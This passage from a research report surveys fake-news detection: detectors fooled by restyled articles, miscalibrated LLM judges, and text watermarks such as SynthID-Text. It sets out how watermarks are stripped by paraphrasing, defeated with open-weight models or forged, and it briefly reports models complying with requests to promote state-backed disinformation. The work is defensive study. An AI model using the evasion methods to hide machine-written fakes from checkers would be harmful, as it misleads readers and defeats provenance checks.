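Here ỹ is the verdict on the original article, ỹ_R the verdict on the sober version and ỹ_F the verdict on the lurid one. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is calculated as Σ p log(p/q), with p for the original and q for the rewrite, and is zero when they match. Suppose the detector gives the false story about bacteria in Dunmere's pool a 90% chance of being false in the original, 85% in the lurid version and 30% in the sober one. The divergence is about 0.01 for the lurid version and 0.79 for the sober one, so L_style, their average, is about 0.40. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the sober version, and training pushes that verdict back towards the others.

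A detector could avoid this penalty by giving every story the same verdict. The news term, L_news, prevents that by penalising wrong verdicts on the original article. It equals −log of the probability the detector gave to the correct label, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

The attribution term, L_attr, trains the detector to identify problems with an article's content. For each false training article, GPT-3.5 selects whichever of four problems apply: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, and biased opinion. The detector has to predict the same list from each version of the article, and to predict none of the problems for true articles.

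| Collection | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

SheepDog's F1 score on restyled articles was 33 points higher than RoBERTa's for LUN, 5 points higher for PolitiFact and 3 points higher for GossipCop. SheepDog also did better on LUN's original articles. LUN's test articles come from sites that don't appear in its training set, so a detector that has learned the writing styles of particular sites is at a disadvantage even when the articles haven't been restyled.

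Almost all of the benefit came from the rewritten training articles. When Wu and colleagues left those out, the score on restyled LUN articles fell to 53.3, about the same as plain RoBERTa's. When they left out the reasons instead, it fell by less than a point, to 84.8. The reasons are still useful to a human reviewer, because SheepDog can show the likely problem with a story. It correctly marked a story about cannabis oil curing cancer as false or misleading in its original form and in two restyled versions.

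But SheepDog doesn't look anything up, so when it ignores the style of a local story, such as the one about Dunmere's pool, it has very little left to base a judgement on.

### Tones that the detector has not met

A detector trained to ignore some tones may still react to others. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the test articles to express four emotions. SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact was 88.8% for the originals, 84.2% for angry versions, 79.9% for sad ones, 76.1% for joyful ones and 71.7% for happy ones. Anger is probably the closest of the four to the "emotionally triggering" tone in SheepDog's training. The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so each one changes accuracy by about a point. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to between 85.9% and 88.4% on LUN's 1,500 test articles, and barely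 changed on GossipCop.

Guo and colleagues improved most of these results slightly by supplying their own detector with background notes on each story. GPT-4o wrote the notes from the original article, which someone who comes across a restyled version usually doesn't have.

Removing emotion from articles can also make SheepDog misclassify them. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model rewrite articles with neutral sentiment. SheepDog then labelled 93% of GossipCop's true stories as false. It had done well on GossipCop in the other tests, so the errors may be due to something particular to this set of rewrites, but the result is a reason not to rely on a detector trained against only one kind of rewriting.

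Tahmasebi and colleagues' detector, AdSent, rewrites every article in neutral prose before judging it, and is trained on articles rewritten the same way. It correctly classified 87.8% of the neutral articles in PolitiFact and 79.4% of those in GossipCop. On PolitiFact articles in the styles of CNN, the *New York Times* and the two tabloids, its accuracy was between 84% and 88%, higher than SheepDog's.

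*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdStyle, a method for training fake news detectors. In each of ten rounds of training, a language model proposes 30 ways of rewriting the articles, so the method doesn't rely on a fixed list of tones. The program keeps three that confuse the current detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another, and trains the detector on the rewritten articles.

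The AdStyle researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random false story as more suspicious than a random true one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On restyled PolitiFact articles, AdStyle scored 0.94 and SheepDog 0.90. With only a tenth of the training articles, the gap was wider, with AdStyle at 0.78 and SheepDog at 0.65. On GossipCop, the gap almost disappeared with the full training set. AdStyle also kept its lead on PolitiFact when Google's Gemini Pro rewrote the articles instead of GPT-3.5.

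In *Style-News*, Wang, Chang and Peng (2024) trained one program to imitate particular publishers and two others to identify which publisher a text resembles and whether a machine wrote it, but not whether it is true. The program that detects machine writing had an F1 score of 98.6 on a collection of Voice of America articles and machine-written fakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using it against fake news assumes that machine-written news is false. The imitator was based on GPT-2, a very old model, and the program that identifies publishers would attribute a perfect imitation of the *Dunmere Courier* to the *Courier*.

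### When a language model is the judge

Many people now skip specialised detectors and ask a general language model whether a story is true. The model's confidence also matters, because a platform might send only low-confidence verdicts to a person for review. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested whether confidence gives any warning when someone has restyled an article.

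A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and so on for other levels. To measure this, researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| ÷ n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

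Here n is the number of verdicts, B_m is one of the groups, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model judges 100 articles. It is 95% confident about 80 of them and gets 76 right, which is 95%. It is 65% confident about the other 20 and gets 11 right, which is 55%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02. If restyling doesn't change the model's confidence but cuts the right answers to 32 and 8, accuracy falls to 40% in both groups, and the error rises to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.49.

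Singh and colleagues tested three open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on the original and restyled articles that SheepDog's designers had published. On the original LUN articles, LLaMA was right 86.9% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.016. Its accuracy fell to 37.1% on the most damaging of the four restyled sets and averaged about 49% across all four. Its calibration error across the four sets averaged 0.335, which implies that it was still about 82% confident. Anyone who used that confidence to choose which verdicts to double-check would have missed most of the mistakes.

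The other models followed the same pattern on all three collections. In the worst restyled set, every model's accuracy was significantly below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. A model that relies on tone fails in this way when true stories are written like tabloid articles and false ones like CNN reports.

The researchers also traced how the models reach each verdict. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers read off a provisional answer after each one. With original articles, the models were overconfident when an answer first appeared, and the last few layers then lowered that confidence to a realistic level. With restyled articles, this correction largely failed.

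### Why sober rewrites looked harmless

Singh and colleagues then compared rewrites in different tones. Sober rewrites changed the calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10, while sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to 58–83% of its original level. Taken at face value, these surprising results suggest that false news in sober prose is hardly a threat, although a forger would want to write in that style.

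This is probably because the test rewrote both true and false stories and combined the results. Sober wording can make a judge more willing to accept any story, which raises accuracy on true stories and lowers it on false ones. These effects can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Singh and colleagues didn't report errors separately for true and false stories, but they list doing so as future work.

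Tahmasebi and colleagues did report them, for a closely related model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. GossipCop's test set has 792 true stories and 792 false ones:

| Version of the articles | True stories judged true | False stories judged false | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 633 | 267 | 56.8% |
| Neutral | 630 | 201 | 52.5% |
| Positive | 391 | 438 | 52.3% |
| Negative | 361 | 505 | 54.7% |

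Changing the style altered overall accuracy by less than five points, but the kind of mistake depended on the new style. With either sort of emotional wording, the model labelled far more stories false, including hundreds of true ones. With neutral wording, it detected a quarter fewer false stories overall. Of the 267 false stories it had originally detected, it labelled 128 true after they were rewritten in neutral prose. On PolitiFact, it did the same with 10 of the 22 it had originally detected.

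The two sets of results partly disagree. On PolitiFact, neutral wording cut LLaMA-3.1's overall accuracy from 74% to 62%, a larger drop than a negative tone caused, while Singh's models stayed well calibrated on sober versions of PolitiFact articles. The difference may come from the different instructions used to produce the rewrites, or from chance, since 90 test articles is a small sample.

The restyled sets that produced the fall from 87% to 37% have a similar problem, because both the true and the false stories in them were disguised. LLaMA's accuracy on LUN was about 37% when the true stories imitated the *National Enquirer* and about 59% when they imitated *The Sun*. True stories make up half of each set, so if the false stories were the same in both, its accuracy on the true ones must have differed by about 44 points, and its accuracy on the false ones could have been anything from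 about 18% to 74%. The fall to 37% is good evidence that the model relies on style, but it isn't an estimate of how often a forger would succeed.

Some judgements that look like mistakes on sensational rewrites may be correct, because rewriting can change the facts. An expert who compared 30 of Tahmasebi's rewrites with their originals found that all ten neutral ones had kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones had not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. Singh and colleagues add that sensational rewrites might make a model worse at any task, such as naming an article's topic, but they did not test this.

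### Newer models and celebrity news

The models in these experiments are small and old, so the chatbots people use now may not fail in the same way. Lai tested four much stronger models from early 2026 on GossipCop, though companies have released better ones since. These four read only the text of each article and had no web access. The table shows how often they called a true story fake.

| Model | Celebrity gossip (1,421 true stories) | Hard news (379 true stories) |
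|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were clearly more likely to label true gossip fake than true hard news, while Claude and Gemini rarely labelled any true story fake. To find out whether tone was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the true gossip stories as hard news. No model made fewer errors on the rewritten stories, which suggests that breathless wording was not the main cause. GPT-5.2 labelled 16 of the 50 fake, up from 11. DeepSeek labelled five fake both times, though not the same five, and Claude and Gemini each labelled one more fake than before.

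These models therefore seem less affected by tone than LLaMA was, at least on true stories. The rewrites were 40% shorter than the originals, and the lost detail may have made some less believable. Many of the stories are several years old, so the events may have been in the models' training data, in which case the models may not have needed to judge the prose. Lai did not restyle any false stories, so the test does not show whether these models would rate a false story as true if it were written like a CNN report.

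A model may also wrongly flag few true stories only because it rarely calls anything fake. Lai measured detection of false stories only for DeepSeek, which caught 51.3% of 347. If 50 of every 1,000 celebrity stories were false, DeepSeek would correctly flag about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 166 true ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. When Lai asked DeepSeek again about 249 true stories that it had called fake, its verdict changed on 94, although the settings should have made its answers repeatable.

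Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker specialising in entertainment corrected its verdicts on 77 of the 155 stories it still got wrong, without reducing the share of false stories it caught. A similar instruction did not help GPT-5.2 in a small trial, where it corrected three mistakes and introduced seven.

### Checking each claim against evidence

An evidence-based checker is a program that works more like a human fact-checker. It picks out the claims in a story and searches for documents about each one. A language model then decides whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. A forger who rewrites an article in a flat or furious style changes neither the claim that Dunmere's council found dangerous bacteria in the pool nor the council's water tests. Restyling therefore affects the verdict much less, though a model can still pick out the wrong claim or give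 too much weight to a document that reads like professional news.

Such a checker can miss a slant created by leaving out facts. Every detail in the slanted report about the pool closure would pass, and the program would detect that the roof repairs had been left out only if it compared the article with a fuller account.

Language models have more trouble finding the right evidence than reading it. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The standard models did badly, and versions that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were on the web. When they instead supplied the models with material from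 a collection of PolitiFact's summaries, macro F1 rose by 233% on average. Because F1 can't exceed 1, a model that improved that much must have started at 0.30 or below.

This agrees with the finding of Suzgun and colleagues that when chatbots get news questions wrong, it is usually because they retrieved the wrong page. Both results come from models that developers have since replaced, and better search would narrow the gap. But the summaries also contained the conclusions of human fact-checkers, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can match a claim to a finished fact-check, and much weaker evidence that it could have done the original checking.

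When a false story first appears, no fact-check of it exists yet. *LiveFact* (2026) criticises earlier tests for giving models a "God-view", with all the relevant evidence already assembled. Its own test releases the evidence in slices by date, so a model has to judge a claim from what was available at the time. It also scores a model's reasoning from that evidence separately from its ability to classify a claim using what it learned in training. Without that separation, a model can appear good at checking news because its training data included the outcome.

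*Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) addresses the same difficulty, presenting 3,487 articles from June 2024 to September 2025 about developing events for which there was little evidence. Its detector, EASE, first assesses the available evidence and then chooses among several specialised judges. It performed substantially better on recent news than earlier detectors. But a program that falls back on an article's wording when evidence is lacking becomes vulnerable to restyling again, at the time when a false story is spreading fastest.

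A search can also return evidence that forgers have planted, such as a dozen differently worded copies of one lie on CopyCop's sites. A program that only counted matching pages would wrongly rate the lie as true.

Some claims leave no public evidence, and a program that has to answer "real" or "fake" may therefore label them false. Lai examined 85 cases in which GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek had rejected a true celebrity story. In 29 of them, the main reason was that the model classed a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. In another 21, the main reason was distrust of entertainment journalism in general. A checker that can answer "not enough evidence" avoids calling claims false just because evidence is missing, but it still can't separate true private claims from invented ones.

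## Watermarking text when it is generated

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to text as the model generates it, so that a matching detector can find it later. Detectors that don't use watermarks look for traces that the model leaves by accident, and fine-tuning can remove most of these. A watermark doesn't depend on clichés or tone, so text in the style of the *Dunmere Courier* or Mayor Pellow can carry one as well as any other text.

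### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that is simple enough to check by hand. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a raw score for how well it would fit next.
2. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token and feeds the result to a random number generator. The same key and token always produce the same numbers.
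3. Using those numbers, the program splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is called γ, and here it is a half.
4. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them.

Suppose the model has written "The roof is" and gives "leaking" a 60% chance and "failing" a 40% chance. With a δ of 2, the chance of "leaking" rises to 92% if only "leaking" is green, and falls to 17% if only "failing" is green. If both words are on the same list, their chances stay the same.

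The bonus has almost no effect where only one word makes sense. After "Barack", the model will nearly always write "Obama", even if "Obama" is red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also analysed a stricter version that bans red tokens. This makes the watermark stronger, but it would sometimes prevent the model from writing "Obama".

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recreates the lists for each token and counts the green ones. Somebody who writes without the key will hit the green list about half the time, while the watermarked model will hit it more often. The detector then calculates a z-score:

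z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The score measures how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000.

### Why length matters

An article and a quotation can have the same share of green tokens and get very different scores. In this example, 64% of the tokens are green in both:

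| | Article | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 25 |
| Green tokens | 128 | 16 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 100 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation | 7.07 | 2.5 |
| z | 28 ÷ 7.07 = 4.0 | 3.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.4 |

The article, at about 150 words, scores right at the threshold. The quotation scores far below it. If each token has an even chance of being green, 16 or more out of 25 will be green about 11% of the time. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text must be four times as long to double its score. Even if each of the twelve words in the remark about swimming in the sea were a single green token, z would be only 3.5.

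The z-score also slightly overstates the evidence for a watermark. For the 25-token quotation, it gives an 8% chance of a result this high, but the true chance is 11%. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors based on z-scores produce more false positives than the theory predicts, and uses exact counts instead.

Repetition can cause false positives too. If the key makes "that" green after "that's", every "and that's that" in one of Pellow's speeches adds another green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

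In a test on about 500 news-style passages from a small model, each 200 tokens long, an average of 159.5 tokens per passage were green, and the detector found 98.4% of the passages. It mostly missed passages in which the model repeated memorised text, because the model had few real choices of token there.

### How SynthID-Text differs

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) illustrates this with eight candidates. The software draws them from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. The secret key and the preceding four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in each round. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score and breaks ties at random. After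 three rounds, the remaining candidate becomes the next token. The detector later recalculates the scores and averages them. The average should be close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

The table shows the chance that the model writes "leaking" in the roof example, under one round of this tournament and under the green-list scheme.

| Which word the key favours | No watermark | Green list, δ = 2 | One tournament round |
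|---|---|---|---|
| Only "leaking" | 60% | 92% | 84% |
| Only "failing" | 60% | 17% | 36% |
| Both or neither | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average over all keys | 60% | 57% | 60% |

On average, the green list makes the likelier word's probability slightly lower than the model's original 60%. The tournament leaves it at exactly 60%, because the key changes only the source of the randomness. Dathathri and colleagues call this version non-distortionary. Letting more than two candidates compete in each match makes the watermark easier to detect but reduces the quality of the text somewhat.

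To test whether users would notice the watermark, Google randomly sent some requests to its Gemini chatbot through a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses with and without the mark. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, both well within what chance could produce. This test measured the quality of the answers, not how well the detector worked. Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare a smaller model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

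Google ran both of those tests itself. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the published version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers did. On code, one model lost three points of correctness and the other had no measurable loss.

### Who watermarks text and who can check it

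In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Google watermarked its text while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had also adopted text watermarks in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marking. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes its watermark as a version of SynthID-Text. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI built its own watermark, textGrain, and began introducing it in October.

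| Company | Text that carries the watermark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers (as of November 2025) |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners | Eligible organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some business customers |
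| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; business customers elsewhere can switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists most of the company's older models as supported, though some don't carry the mark reliably under every setting.

A resident of Dunmere therefore can't run any of these detectors on a suspect article, though the *Courier* could apply for access. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. A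 public detector would also let forgers check whether a text still carried the watermark.

OpenAI's regional approach leaves a large gap. If someone in Ohio uses ChatGPT to write a fake article about an American candidate, the text will have no watermark by default.

Each detector finds only its own company's mark, so a checker may have to consult several. The problem would get much worse if every company that hosts an open-weight model added its own watermark. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hundred companies offer the same model with a hundred different keys. Anyone checking a suspect post would have to ask all hundred companies. False alarms would also add up. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their mistakes were independent, about 63% of human texts would be flagged by at least one detector. The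 stricter threshold of 4 would reduce that figure to about 0.3%.

Outsiders also have to trust what companies say about their watermarks. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key and then trace a text to a customer by finding the matching key. They have no evidence that any company does this, but outsiders could not detect it.

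### What weakens a watermark

Even unedited, short passages often escape detection. Rijo reports OpenAI's own results for texts about psychology, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught about 80% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400 tokens. When a quarter of the words had changed, the detection rate fell to 17%.

The green-list scheme helps to explain such losses. Changing one token also disrupts the test for the next, whose lists depend on it. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, would be unchanged and still follow the same token. The article with 128 green tokens would then score about 2.2 instead of 4.0. A strongly marked article with 159.5 green tokens would drop from 8.4 to 4.7 and still pass the test. A scheme that depends on the preceding four tokens, as SynthID-Text did in Google's experiments,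 loses more, because only about 24% of the tokens would be unchanged and keep their whole context. Real edits tend to cluster in particular sentences, which leaves more of the pattern intact. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that watermarks of this kind largely survive light editing, but that paraphrasing and translation weaken them considerably.

Someone can weaken a watermark without intending to hide anything. Adobe Experience League's *The AI Watermark Paradox* gives the example of an office that uses one model to draft a text and a second to rewrite it in the house style. The page cites later work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which watermarks could survive paraphrasing, but detectors sometimes needed much more text to find them. The second model may also add its own watermark, so restyling can replace one company's watermark with another's or put a watermark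 on a true story that a reporter wrote by hand.

The design of a watermark affects how well it survives heavy editing. Like the green-list scheme, textGrain divides the vocabulary into groups, but it also limits the key's influence on which tokens are chosen, so that a model's answers to the same question stay varied. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analysed mathematically how this affects detection. Suppose that a share n^−p of the tokens in an n-token text still carries the watermark after editing, and that the model has a chance of about n^−q of choosing a token other than the most likely one. As texts get longer, a detector can find the basic version of textGrain only if p + q is below 1/2. For Aaronson's design, 2p + q must be below 1, which is easier to satisfy.

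In a text of 10,000 tokens with p and q both at 0.3, about 6% of the tokens still carry the mark, and the most likely next word usually has a probability of about 94%. Aaronson's design meets its condition (0.9 is below 1), but textGrain doesn't (0.6 is above 0.5). These conditions describe what happens as texts grow ever longer, so they don't predict the result for any particular article. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the weakness to the way textGrain works rather than to the goal of keeping answers varied, and they constructed a simple scheme that has the same goal but avoids the weakness.

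Predictable wording leaves little room for any watermark. In one round of the tournament with two possible words, the chosen word has a score of 1 with probability 0.5 + p(1 − p)/2, where p is the probability of the likelier word. That is 62% when the two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, but only 50.5% when they have probabilities of 99% and 1%. Reaching a z-score of 4 would take about 280 tokens in the first case and over 160,000 in the second. Real systems use many rounds and need less text, but predictable wording still needs more than open-ended wording. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", which has only one correct continuation. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, detection of watermarked code was close to chance. OpenAI also detected watermarks much less often in mathematical text.

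This matters for restyled articles because style transfer keeps the content the same. A model that rewrites a report on the pool closure has to keep the names, the vote and the quotations, so the watermark can only go into the words around them. Better models may leave even less room for a watermark, since Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words.

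Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how it chooses words, so they can leave out the watermark. CopyCop's operators had already moved to models on their own servers, so the companies' watermarks would not mark what they publish now. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to enforce watermarks on open-weight models.

Because of these gaps, the absence of a detected watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote an article. Suppose the *Courier* has access to one company's detector, and that company's models wrote 30 of every 100 machine-written fake articles. If the detector catches 80% of those 30, it finds 24 of the 100 fakes and misses 76. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1 of every 100 articles written by people. If an editor initially thinks an article has a 50% chance of being a machine-written fake and a 50% chance of being a person's work, detecting a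 watermark raises the chance of a fake to 96%, but finding none lowers it only to 43%.

### Forged watermarks

Someone can also forge a watermark in text that the model did not write. Dathathri and colleagues list this, known as spoofing, among the technique's open problems. It could make a genuine statement look machine-made. If Pellow really had promised the pool site to a builder, somebody who wanted to protect him could circulate a copy of the letter with a forged watermark and call it an AI fake. The watermark would give this use of the "liar's dividend" apparent scientific support. Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but a forger may be able to learn something about the pattern from a large amount of marked text.

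A related problem is that a watermark made to survive editing also survives edits that change a text's meaning. Suppose that Pellow's office uses a watermarked model to announce that the pool will reopen in May, in 200 tokens, 160 of them green. Changing "May" to "June" affects at most two tokens in the test, so the score can fall only from 8.5 to about 8.2. The detector would still attribute the altered announcement to the model, whereas a digital signature would no longer match. A watermark therefore shows that a model probably wrote much of a text, but not that the text is unaltered.

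Genuine watermarks can mislead a checker too. Anthropic warns that text proofread, translated or summarised by Claude can carry a watermark even though the ideas came from somebody else. If Pellow wrote a letter in English and had Claude translate it for Dunmere's Polish residents, the Polish version would be watermarked but still be his. Light proofreading would usually leave too few of the model's words for the detector to find a watermark. As more official statements contain machine-written passages, a watermark will become weaker evidence of forgery, just as a flag from an ordinary detector does.

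### Whether a determined forger can always remove it

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that "strong" watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the text significantly worse.

The argument is that most requests have an enormous number of good answers, and a detector can treat only a small share of these as watermarked without constantly flagging human writing. An attacker who can keep moving from one good answer to another will eventually reach an unmarked one, because most of the answers within reach are unmarked. The attacker does not need to know the key or how the watermark was designed.

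The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make changes that often preserve quality, and that a series of such changes can reach a wide range of good answers. Zhang and colleagues expect these conditions to become easier to meet as models improve, because better models also judge and revise text better. They tested the argument on three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme, and removed all three with only minor loss of quality.

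The assumption that a request has many good answers can fail. If only a few answers are acceptable, as with a sum or an exact quotation, an attacker cannot change the text enough to remove a watermark, but there is also too little choice of wording to embed one. A more practical objection is that some forgers may not bother to remove the watermark, even though the proof shows that removal is possible. An operation that publishes thousands of articles would have to process all of them and check the results, while somebody who makes a single fake may not know that the watermark exists.

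Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* treats detection as one of several tools. DC Weekly's operators carelessly published articles with the model's own notes still in them, including one about Fox News, so they probably would not have removed an invisible watermark. If OpenAI had watermarked its text in 2023, investigators with access to the detector might have recognised the rewritten stories without waiting for such mistakes.

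Watermarks are also more useful against a whole site than against one article, because a checker can combine the evidence across articles. If editing has reduced each article's z-score to 1, no single article will look suspicious. But the combined score grows with the square root of the number of articles, so 25 articles of similar length would together score 5. The checker would need to know, or guess correctly, which company's model the site used.

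Watermarking doesn't help much with invented statements. A careless local rival who asks ChatGPT for one callous sentence may not try to remove the watermark, but one sentence is too short for the detector to find it. Determined forgers can use a model that has no watermark, which is even simpler than removing one.

### Keeping a record of outputs

Dathathri and colleagues describe an alternative to watermarking in which a company stores everything its models write and lets checkers search the record. This doesn't change the model's choice of words, so it would work equally well for predictable text. It could also find short quotations. If a model had produced "If folks want a swim, the sea is free", a search for those exact words might find it, although nine words are far too few for a watermark to be detected.

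Dates would be essential. If the record showed that a model wrote the sentence on Monday and the post appeared on Tuesday, the *Courier* would have strong evidence of where the words came from. If the first match came on Wednesday, somebody had probably asked a chatbot about a remark already in circulation. Even a match from Monday would not rule out that Pellow read the sentence and then said it. Common phrases would also turn up by chance in billions of conversations.

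To find reworded text, the search would have to compare meanings as well as exact words. This would produce more false matches, especially for news, since many people ask models to summarise the same events. Storing only hashes, the fixed-length numbers used in digital signatures, would reveal less about users, but changing a single character in the text would then prevent a match.

The main drawback of searching a record of past model outputs is the risk to privacy. Dathathri and colleagues note that the approach requires companies to access and store every interaction with their models. People use these models to draft medical questions, legal letters and private messages, and a thief who broke into the record could read all of them. A government could also use the search to ask whether a model had helped to write an anonymous leaflet and, if the record included account details, who had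 requested it. By contrast, a watermark that uses one key for everybody reveals only that the company's model was probably involved.

Companies already keep some records of what users ask for. OpenAI's accounts of influence operations show that its investigators could see particular users' requests. A search tool for outside checkers would expose users' text to people who otherwise have no reason to see it. A company could limit the loss of privacy by letting approved fact-checkers submit a suspect passage and telling them only whether it matched a record and when that record was made. But the search would miss text from companies that didn't take part and from open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

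## What AI companies, platforms and lawmakers can require

Some defences apply before there is a fake to detect. An AI company can refuse to write the text or close the account of the person who asked for it. Social networks can limit its spread, and governments can require labels or punish the forger.

### What the developers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet, including "fabricated statements". That covers the remark invented for Mayor Pellow and the bacteria story written up as a *Courier* article. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". It also forbids spreading content through sites that falsely pose as independent of each other, as CopyCop's did. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas,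 a service that tracks such documents.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban impersonation, deceit and election interference without defining them. They also ban using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They give a photorealistic image and a voice as examples of likeness, but not a writing style. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to use ChatGPT to help draft a speech that a person will deliver. It bans everyone from using ChatGPT to produce campaign messages at scale, even if a person reviews each one, or to write fake endorsements or fake letters from voters.

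Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating "an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". It also forbids deceiving people by claiming that a human alone created generated content. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

### Why a single request reveals so little

These rules depend largely on why someone wants a text and what they do with it afterwards. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for two blunt sentences in which Pellow dismisses complaints about the pool. The user could be a satirist, Pellow's press officer, a teacher preparing a lesson on false quotations, or a forger. The model would receive the same request from each of them and give much the same answer. The satirist differs from the forger in labelling the text, which happens after the conversation ends.

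A request to restyle an article reveals even less about the user's intent. The forger pastes in the note about bacteria, a *Courier* reporter pastes in notes from the council meeting, and both ask for a news story. The model usually cannot tell that the claim about the pool is false.

A company could make its model decline every request to write as a living politician. This would stop careless forgers, but also speechwriters and satirists, who probably make far more of these requests.

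### How often models comply

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 17 models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The researchers used only claims that a language model had rated as highly harmful and that an automated fact-check had not found to be true. None of the requests mentioned propaganda or where the claim came from. A model counted as complying if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful, for instance by adding fake citations. For comparison, the researchers asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics.

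| Model | Promoted the state-backed claim | Made the claim more harmful | Promoted a harmless fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% |
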